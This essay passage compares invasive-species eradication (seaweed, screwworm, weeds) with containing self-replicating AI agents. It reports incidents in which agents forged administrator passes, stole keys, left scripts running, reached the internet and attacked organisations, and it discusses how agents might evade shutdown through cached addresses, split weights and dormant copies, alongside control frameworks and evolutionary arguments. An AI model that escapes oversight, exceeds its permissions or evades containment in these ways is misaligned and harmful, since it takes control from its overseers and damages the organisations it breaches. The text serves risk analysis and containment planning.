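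In June 2000 a diver checking eelgrass found the same strain in a lagoon at Carlsbad, north of San Diego. California biologists knew what it had done in the Mediterranean, and crews began treating it 17 days later. They covered each patch with plastic sheeting, sealed the edges and pumped chlorine underneath. Pulling the plants up could have spread the strain, because a small fragment can grow into a new plant. Crews also treated a second infestation, in Huntington Harbour.

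Divers last found the seaweed in 2002 but kept searching until 2006, when officials declared it eradicated. Only those later searches, which found nothing, could establish that the seaweed was gone. The campaign cost about $7 million. In 2001 California also banned the sale and possession of *Caulerpa taxifolia* and several similar species, so that aquarium owners would not reintroduce them. The ban left out some relatives, and one of them appeared in Newport Bay in 2021.

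A fast response also worked in Darwin, Australia, in 1999. Biologists found a Caribbean species of mussel in a 12.5-hectare bay, probably within six months of its arrival. The authorities closed the bay and treated it with bleach and copper sulphate, and the mussel disappeared.

### The screwworm and its barrier

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, and its larvae eat the flesh. To eradicate it, the US Department of Agriculture released millions of sterile flies from aircraft. The method suits this species because a female usually mates only once.

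Releasing sterile males becomes more effective as the population shrinks, whereas hunting goats becomes less effective. Suppose an area has a million wild females and a million wild males. A female with a fertile mate leaves five daughters that survive to breed, and aircraft release nine million sterile males every generation.

| Generation | Wild females | Share that mate with a sterile male |
|---|---|---|
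| 1 | 1,000,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 94.7% |
| 3 | 132,000 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 9,500 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 50 | Nearly all |
| 6 | Fewer than 1 | – |

With three million sterile males instead of nine, a quarter of the females would mate with fertile males. The population would grow to 1.25 million in the next generation, so the releases would slow its growth but never remove the flies.

*Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the United States considered the screwworm fly eradicated in 1966. But flies kept arriving from Mexico, and the country recorded 95,000 cases in 1972. The United States and its partners therefore pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to eastern Panama, where the land is narrow. From 2006, a factory in Panama supplied sterile flies for weekly releases near the Colombian border. These releases could never end, because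 the fly is native to South America and still lives there.

In 2023 Panama and Costa Rica identified a new outbreak, and the fly spread north again through every country in Central America and into Mexico. Saltman (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US*, attributes the comeback to organised crime. Smugglers move cattle north through Central America, and a truck can carry an infested animal past a barrier of sterile flies. By October 2026, Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people.

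The first US case of this outbreak followed on June 3, 2026, in a Texas calf. *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026) reports that November was the worst month so far, with more than 100 cases, over half of the US total. The outbreak is still far smaller than in 1972, but Mexico has more than 1,500 active cases, so clearing the US cases would not be enough.

Davies (2026) reports in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage of sterile flies is hampering the response. A factory in southern Mexico could once make about 500 million a week, but it closed around 2012. The original campaign had kept the region free of the fly for years, so there was no longer a reason to keep paying for spare capacity. A new plant in Texas, due to open in April 2027, will be able to release 300 million a week.

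### The same conditions for AI agents

No established population of AI agents is known to exist, so the analysis below does not draw on experience of removing one. Such a population could consist of copies of an agent running on thousands of machines that belong to companies, universities and households in many countries.

If the number of copies doubles every week, responders have to remove more than half of them every week, including the weeks when hardly any are left. If they clear 99% of 10,000 copies and then stop, the remaining 100 will be back to 10,000 in under seven weeks. Unlike goat hunters, responders can scan everywhere automatically once they know what a copy looks like, so finding the last copy takes little more work than finding the first. But any copies the scan misses could alter their files and warn others, so the agents might learn more from a series of partial clean-ups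 than the responders do.

Removing all the copies at once would be safer, as is done with rodents using poisoned bait. This is possible if the copies all depend on one company's model or one stolen key, because the provider can refuse all their requests together. Copies that run an open-weight model on captured machines have no such common weakness.

Open-weight models also make it very hard to keep agents from being reintroduced from outside. Even if responders removed every running copy, anyone who had kept the model and its harness could start the agents again. Some people might want to do so, just as farmers who wanted a rabbit virus in New Zealand smuggled it in. The realistic aim for such a population may be continuing control, which for the screwworm meant releasing sterile flies every week for years.

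To reach every agent, responders have to get into machines they do not own. Some of these machines are switched off, some belong to people who ignore warnings, and some are in countries that will not cooperate. Agents are also more like mink than muskrats in that distance gives no protection, because an agent can copy itself to another continent as easily as to the next room.

The Windows worm Conficker, which appeared in 2008, shows how long ordinary software can last. Microsoft had already published a fix for the flaw it used. Security companies took over the web addresses where it was supposed to get instructions, and its makers abandoned it. Even so, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari and colleagues, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. Conficker lasted because so many owners never cleaned their computers, even though it could not plan or hide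 in new ways.

A small number of agents would be harder to find than seaweed in a lagoon, because there is no fixed area to search. Responders might adapt the Judas goat method by setting up a decoy message board, since OpenAI's agents readily joined boards they found. Like feral pigs, agents that worked alone would not give themselves away this way.

Support for the search might also fade quickly. A company that has lost a week's business wants its servers back, and the last few copies may be doing no visible harm. The people paying for the search would see few results, much like the divers in California after 2002.

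### Circuit breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to escape oversight. For example, many agents might compete for the same resources too fast for anyone to step in. Breaking the connections between them ends the problem. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

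For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic mechanisms that disconnect systems when some measure passes a limit. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading during a crash. People can reset them quickly, and a breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected. For adversarial cases, officials would take increasingly severe steps, each requiring higher authority than the last. They would keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

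The measures fall into three classes:

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools used against the agent |
| 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks | Shutdown of networks and computing centres, with other countries' help |
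| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and factories |

A class of measures becomes justified when the incident does roughly as much damage as the measures would. Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for when humanity is about to lose control altogether.

One class 0 example, published in May 2026, is an agent in a data centre that spreads malware through unknown flaws until people detect and stop it. OpenAI's incident two months later was fairly similar, but it is hard to say which of the framework's two kinds it belongs to. It looks accidental because the agents were trying to pass a test and many of the problems came from their working together. However, they also forged administrators' passes and left scripts running, and a quick reset would not have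 removed the passes or the scripts. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not yet explain how to tell the two kinds apart during an incident.

### Three global options

If agents had already spread around the world, one country might want to act alone and quickly. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three ways the United States might do so if an AI were about to cause a catastrophe.

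| Option | Reach | Side effects | What could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI tools | Machines the tools can break into | Damage to other systems, or loss of control over the tools | Agents that defeat the tools or lock them out |
| Internet shutdown | Most traffic at best | Disruption of finance, public safety and industry | Every existing copy, and some satellite and private links |
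| Electromagnetic pulse | Roughly 100,000 square kilometres at high strength per warhead | Wrecked power grids, possible nuclear war | Shielded machines and backups |

The AI tools come in two forms. A "hunter/killer" would spread from machine to machine and delete the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves and use up the computing time that the rogue AI needs. Vermeer compares the vermin to an invasive pest released on purpose, and Queensland's experience with cane toads is a good reason to be wary of such releases. A built-in kill switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch first. Similarly, restrictions that keep the hunter/killer under human control may make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

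One way to shut down most of the internet is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns site names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an agent could store the addresses and do without the directory. Another way is to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. This would cut off nearly everything, but many of those companies are outside the United States. A third is to physically disable the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables. This could disrupt most traffic, though some would still get through by other routes.

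None of these shutdowns deletes any copies. They would also force responders to organise the clean-up without the internet.

A nuclear warhead exploded high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces damaging voltages in wires and electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, so data centres might suffer less damage than the power grid around them. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable, and the figures give me no reason to disagree.

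Vermeer thinks the AI tools are the most likely of the three to work, although nobody has built them. The paper leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to them. It concludes that countries that had planned together would have better options than one country acting alone.

Vermeer's example of a layered defence starts with the AI tools and follows them with an internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would cut off networks and computing power first, because the tools need time to work, and then use the tools to clear what remains.

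### Dormant copies and the seed bank

Clearing what remains is essential because a shutdown only interrupts the agents. If the internet went off for a week, the copies could not spread, but their files would stay on the disks. When the connection returned, they would have the same credentials and flaws to exploit. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that existed before containment. This happened on a small scale at OpenAI in July, when it resumed tests on a rebuilt package store and an agent reached the internet through it the next day.

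Weeds come back in a similar way from the seed bank, the living seeds dormant in the soil. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* lists seed longevity and the size of the infestation among the most commonly cited predictors of whether a campaign succeeds. The most important factor is keeping the species from getting back in.

Panetta (2011), in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*, estimates the length of a campaign from the size of the infested area, the longest time the seeds survive, and yearly records of where people still find the weed. If seeds last ten years, a site needs about ten years without new seed, and a single plant that sheds seed in the ninth year restarts that period.

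What an agent leaves behind can lie dormant, as seeds do. The key material that agents stole at OpenAI on July 13 was still usable when other agents found it six days later. Unlike seeds, which eventually die, a file can last as long as someone keeps the disk. Operators can set credentials to expire, but no one can do that to a model that people have already downloaded.

Gruetzemacher also imagines an agent that prepares for its removal by splitting its weights among many home devices and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that people are relaxing containment, the program restarts the agent from the pieces. Such an agent would run very slowly, and nobody has shown that an agent could do this. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" until people have checked them. Replacing the computers and network equipment would give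 nearly complete confidence that the agent was gone, at enormous cost.

### Starving agents of hardware

In one important way, agents should be easier to remove than weeds. The soil, water and light a weed needs are almost everywhere, but an agent needs a model running on a suitable chip, and somebody has to pay for the chip and its electricity. The chips that run the largest models are mostly in data centres, whose owners know where they are and can switch them off. Vermeer points out that a rogue AI might have to find what computing power it could on scattered devices, while its opponents could use entire data centres.

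In a real outbreak of the worm that Guan and colleagues built, most copies would depend on a handful of machines with GPUs. Unlike a dandelion's growth, a copy's use of a GPU can also raise the owner's bill or slow the computer, which the owner may notice.

The argument is weaker for small models that can run on gaming computers, because no government has a list of those computers. As small models improve, a capable agent could run on more of the world's computers.

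Cutting off agents' access to GPUs also leaves their stored files intact, because a file on a disk doesn't need a GPU. It could limit the population while responders clean the machines, but the responders would have to finish before the owners switched their GPUs back on.

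## How far the comparison with organisms holds

The case for applying ecologists' experience to AI agents rests on four premises:

1. Agents can multiply.
2. Nobody fully knows the settings they enter.
3. Harm may appear late.
4. Removal gets harder with time.

If all four are true, people should release agents in small numbers and in stages, and make sure they can reverse each stage.

### Testing the four premises

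Agents have put working copies of themselves on machines they took over, but so far only in experiments, where researchers had made the machines easy to attack. Elsewhere, the number of agents grows mainly because people launch more of them, as OpenAI did in July. In this way agents are like wheat, which covers whole plains because farmers sow it. Agents can still do a lot of damage, but what ecologists know about how introduced species establish themselves doesn't yet describe any real population of agents.

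The premise about unknown settings has the most support. Andrew did not know that the gym's system lacked a check, and OpenAI did not know what its package store would let agents do. An agent's surroundings also change faster than a forest does. But a tester can build a closed network and list everything in it, which nobody can do with a forest.

Delayed harm is harder to find among AI agents than among introduced species. In the 2026 incidents the harm came within hours or days, even when it was discovered much later. Anthropic, for example, found a January break-in in August. Ecologists use "lag" to mean a delay before a species spreads or does harm. *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2026) describes a seaweed, *Rugulopteryx okamurae*, that lived in a French lagoon for 13 years without spreading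 or doing visible harm. In 2015 it reached the Strait of Gibraltar, where it quickly took over reefs. An open-weight model could plausibly do no harm until someone gives it a better harness, but the closest case so far is OpenAI's first message board, which agents started two months before the breach.

Whether removal gets harder with time depends on what people are trying to remove. A company can refuse requests to a closed model next year as easily as today. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no one can recall it, so there is hardly any early period when removal is easy. An agent's effects are more like weeds in that they get harder to remove with time, because every hour more people install a faulty package it published or act on a wrong email it sent.

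Some of the comparison's premises are shaky, but its conclusion still holds. If nobody fully knows the setting and some actions are irreversible, small steps make sense whether or not agents ever copy themselves. Drug companies also test in stages, even though drugs don't reproduce.

### The evolutionary argument

A more worrying argument is that agents would evolve to resist removal. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more successors than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks thinks AIs will meet them easily because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

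Hendrycks expects this to favour "selfish" AIs, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whatever their intentions. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to win more business, and other companies will copy it.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the argument in the PNAS paper "Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution". They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people choose which AIs get copied, from an ecosystem scenario, in which AIs reproduce and compete without anyone choosing. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they warn that any imperfect control on reproduction will select for AIs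 that get round it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. An AI would not have to be very clever to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

They think breeding is risky too. Breeding cows for milk does not make them harder to control, but selecting AI systems for intelligence might. They want people to have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, though it is already too late for that with open-weight models.

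The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks people who compare AIs to organisms exaggerate how close the danger is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that AIs are still domesticated because people decide which ones survive and mostly prefer obedient ones. He says it doesn't matter that many people with different goals are making these choices, since the same was true of the medieval farmers who bred crops. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. That example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can use a stranger's server.

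Both sides agree that the ecosystem scenario could be dangerous. *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, accepts that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry also accepts that feral AIs would probably be very hard to stamp out, but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. The Conficker worm fits this expectation, but it lasted for years without evolving, so software can persist without natural selection.

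Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems can already copy themselves, citing Palisade's study among others. They concede that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They also argue that when the worst outcome is the collapse of society, governments should act before the evidence is complete.

### Selection in a simulated market

Selection can change agents under laboratory conditions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most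 profitable agents.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, agents paid one unit for each token (a word or word fragment) they wrote, and wrong answers cost nothing. An agent that wrote 310 tokens a round, about the starting average, would go bankrupt in its fifth round. In a third version, the researchers replaced agents at random.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
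|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the token market, agents that wrote less survived longer but also made more mistakes, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The surviving prompts included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Biologists call these correlated traits, because selecting for one changes the other. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

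The agents did not know the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned these results. The rewording probably did not cause the fall in accuracy, because accuracy did not fall in the random version and may have risen. But the researchers built the copying and the bankruptcies into the experiment and selected for low cost, so the experiment is not direct evidence that agents would evolve to avoid removal.

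Other simulations are less informative. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulated a social network in which AIs got 80–95% of the views. The simulation gave the AIs faster messaging, faster evolution and more influence over recommendations, so this result is unsurprising.

### Whether deployed agents evolve today

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking any agent system for five properties. Many systems in use today have most of them:

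| Property | Agents in use today |
|---|---|
| New agents can start without a person | Yes, when an agent starts helpers |
| Something passes from earlier agents to later ones | Yes, through notes, saved skills and weights |
| What passes on can change | Yes, when agents edit notes or developers retrain models |
| Some versions do better than others | Yes, but people do most of the choosing |
| Agents can act on outside systems | Yes, in many products |

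Having all five would still not prove that agents are evolving by themselves. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, points out that the evidence would also have to show that inherited differences affect which lines of agents leave descendants. The July incident does not meet this standard. Later agents at OpenAI did reuse methods and files from earlier ones. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls the passing on of learned improvements Lamarckian evolution, after the biologist who thought that animals inherit what their parents acquire. But OpenAI decided how many agents to launch, and having useful notes did not give an agent more successors.

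People do still select AI models for the traits they want, but this selection can go wrong in the way Pilgrim and colleagues found. Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 that its staff found more usable, although it lacked the training to accept failure. That version went on to attack real organisations, which nobody had selected it to do. Anthropic's next models overreached much less in tests, as Boudry would expect from a breeder correcting a mistake, but OpenAI's newer models overreached more.

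### Safe agents in an unsafe population

Cadotte proves that a group of agents can break a safety limit even if each agent or family of agents looks safe when tested alone. In one of the examples, authorised agents occasionally make unauthorised copies. Let H be the number of authorised agents and U the number of unauthorised ones. In each generation:

new H = aH

new U = bU + cH

Here a is the average number of authorised successors that each authorised agent leaves, b is the average number of unauthorised successors that each unauthorised agent leaves, and c is the average number of unauthorised copies that each authorised agent makes. If b is below 1, every unauthorised family eventually dies out. But if a is above 1, the unauthorised population as a whole keeps growing, because a growing number of authorised agents keeps starting new families.

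Suppose an operator starts with 1,000 authorised agents and no unauthorised ones, and that a is 1.1, b is 0.5 and c is 0.01. After 25 generations there will be about 180 unauthorised agents. Even if better clean-up reduced b to zero, so that no unauthorised agent left a successor, there would still be about 98. Halving c would halve the number, whatever b is. The operator therefore has to reduce new escapes as well as remove the agents that have already escaped.

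Selection can also make a test result out of date. Suppose 99% of agents make an unauthorised copy in 1% of their attempts to copy themselves. The other 1% do so in 5% of their attempts and leave 20% more successors per generation. At first the average rate is 1.04%, so the population would pass a test that allows up to 2%. After 25 generations the riskier agents make up about half the population and the average is nearly 3%, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

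Two families that would each die out alone can also grow together if each helps the other reproduce. For example, one might be good at finding passwords and the other at installing models. These results are mathematically sound, but they depend on rates that nobody has measured in deployed agents. They are a good reason to test groups of agents over several generations, but they can't yet show how likely such a population is.

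### Where agents differ from organisms

**Agents can plan, and they can share what they find immediately.** A resistant bacterium passes on its resistance mainly to its descendants and close neighbours, whereas one OpenAI agent could pass stolen credentials to hundreds of others in a single message. Because agents can plan, they may not need generations of selection to get round a defence. Future AIs might also design their successors instead of relying on random changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) treats this possibility as radically different from biological evolution. These differences mostly favour the agents, though responders can sometimes read or cut off the channel the agents use to communicate.

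**Agents depend on hardware that people own.** This favours responders, though less so as capable models get small enough for ordinary computers.

**People can instruct and retrain agents.** Both instructions and further training have improved how Claude models behave, whereas nobody can instruct a cane toad to leave native animals alone. This helps whoever controls the model. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs keep much of the friendliness people bred into them, so an escaped AI might stay docile too. But changing a breed of dog takes many generations, while anyone with an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

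**Makers can read logs and replay them.** An ecologist cannot go back to 1935 and release the same toads with one thing changed. Anthropic's researchers did something close to this with their resampled runs, so they could test causes that ecologists usually have to infer. This helps responders a great deal, but only when they have the logs, and someone running a downloaded model on a private server doesn't have to share them.

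**Copies can be identical.** Antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind because bacteria vary. If all the copies of an agent have the same files and depend on the same key, one scan could find them all, or cancelling the key could stop them all. But identical copies also share the same faults. Unlike a small flock of birds, which can suffer from inbreeding, a small group of copies does not. Copies stop being identical in practice once they save different notes.

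Together, these differences make a closed model much easier to control than an introduced species. An open-weight model that can plan, runs on cheap hardware and has no developer monitoring it could be harder to control than such a species.

### Judging by origin or by harm

Ecologists disagree about how much a species' origin should count against it. In "Don't judge species on their origins" (2011), Davis and 18 other ecologists argued that managers should consider whether a species does harm much more than where it came from. For 20 years, staff and volunteers in an Australian park had dug up devil's claw, a Mexican plant, with little evidence that the effort was worthwhile. The United States had fought introduced tamarisk shrubs for about 70 years, partly because they were thought to use too much water. Ecologists later found that the shrubs used about as much water as native plants, and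 an endangered bird now prefers to nest in them. The insect suspected of killing the most trees in North America, however, was a native beetle.

Simberloff (2011), in *Non-natives*, replied on behalf of 141 scientists that hardly anyone held the view Davis was attacking, since nobody tries to eradicate introduced crops such as wheat. His more important objection was that harm can take decades to appear, as it did with the Brazilian pepper shrub in Florida. In another letter on the same pages, Manuel Lerdau and Jacob Wickham pointed out that studying an introduced species' effects can take years, while control is often cheapest soon after people find the species.

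Acting early can also cause harm. *Logical fallacies and invasion biology* gives the example of poison meant for introduced mice in New Zealand, which also killed a rare native bird. The paper raises the question of whether, on Simberloff's view, anyone could ever call a new species harmless. Haubrock and colleagues take a sensible middle position, treating origin as one indicator of risk to weigh together with how far a species could spread and what damage it could do.

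For agents, the nearest equivalent of a species' origin is whether an agent acts inside or outside its scope. Watching the boundary is useful for the reason Lerdau and Wickham gave, since an operator can notice a forbidden connection before anyone knows what harm it will do. But an operator who watches only the boundary will miss harm done inside it, the equivalent of damage by the native beetle. Andrew's assistant, for example, did its damage inside a system it was allowed to use.

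Agents differ from introduced species in that people set the limits on where they may act. An operator chooses an agent's scope, and a server's owner decides who may use the server, whereas barriers such as rivers and mountain ranges set the native ranges of most species. An agent that enters a server without the owner's consent has done something wrong even if it changes nothing. Acting outside its permitted limits is therefore a better reason to stop an agent than origin is to remove a plant. How far the response goes should depend on how much harm the agent did.

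### Which lessons carry over

Some of ecology's lessons are evidence about agents because they don't depend on what is multiplying. A population that loses members faster than it gains them shrinks, whether it consists of moths or programs. Any screening test for a rare danger produces many false alarms. The same mathematics applies to organisms and agents, but its results are only as good as the rates people put into it.

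Lessons about people also carry over to AI, because people run both kinds of containment. A visitor took the grids off Kerr's hives, farmers smuggled a rabbit virus, and governments let their capacity to produce sterile flies decline. None of this depended on the biology of bees, rabbits or flies. AI companies should expect staff to bypass barriers that get in their way, and containment budgets to shrink after a year without incidents.

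Other lessons only suggest questions, which experiments on agents have to answer. Lag phases are a reason to ask what an old open-weight model could do with a new harness. Seed banks are a reason to check what agents from the last test left behind, and propagule pressure is a reason to ask whether 10,000 agents behave differently from ten.

The figures from ecology are the most misleading part of the comparison. The share of introduced species that fail, the speed at which a moth spreads and the success rate of eradication on islands all depend on bodies, climates and physical distances, which don't apply to agents. The fact that most introduced insects die out is therefore not evidence that most escaped agents will.

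Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey, but the best-known exceptions are introduced species. According to Davis, avian malaria, which probably reached Hawaii with imported birds, has killed off more than half of the islands' native bird species. Boudry cites the general pattern as one reason to doubt that feral AIs could wipe out humanity, but it can mislead when AIs are compared to introduced species.
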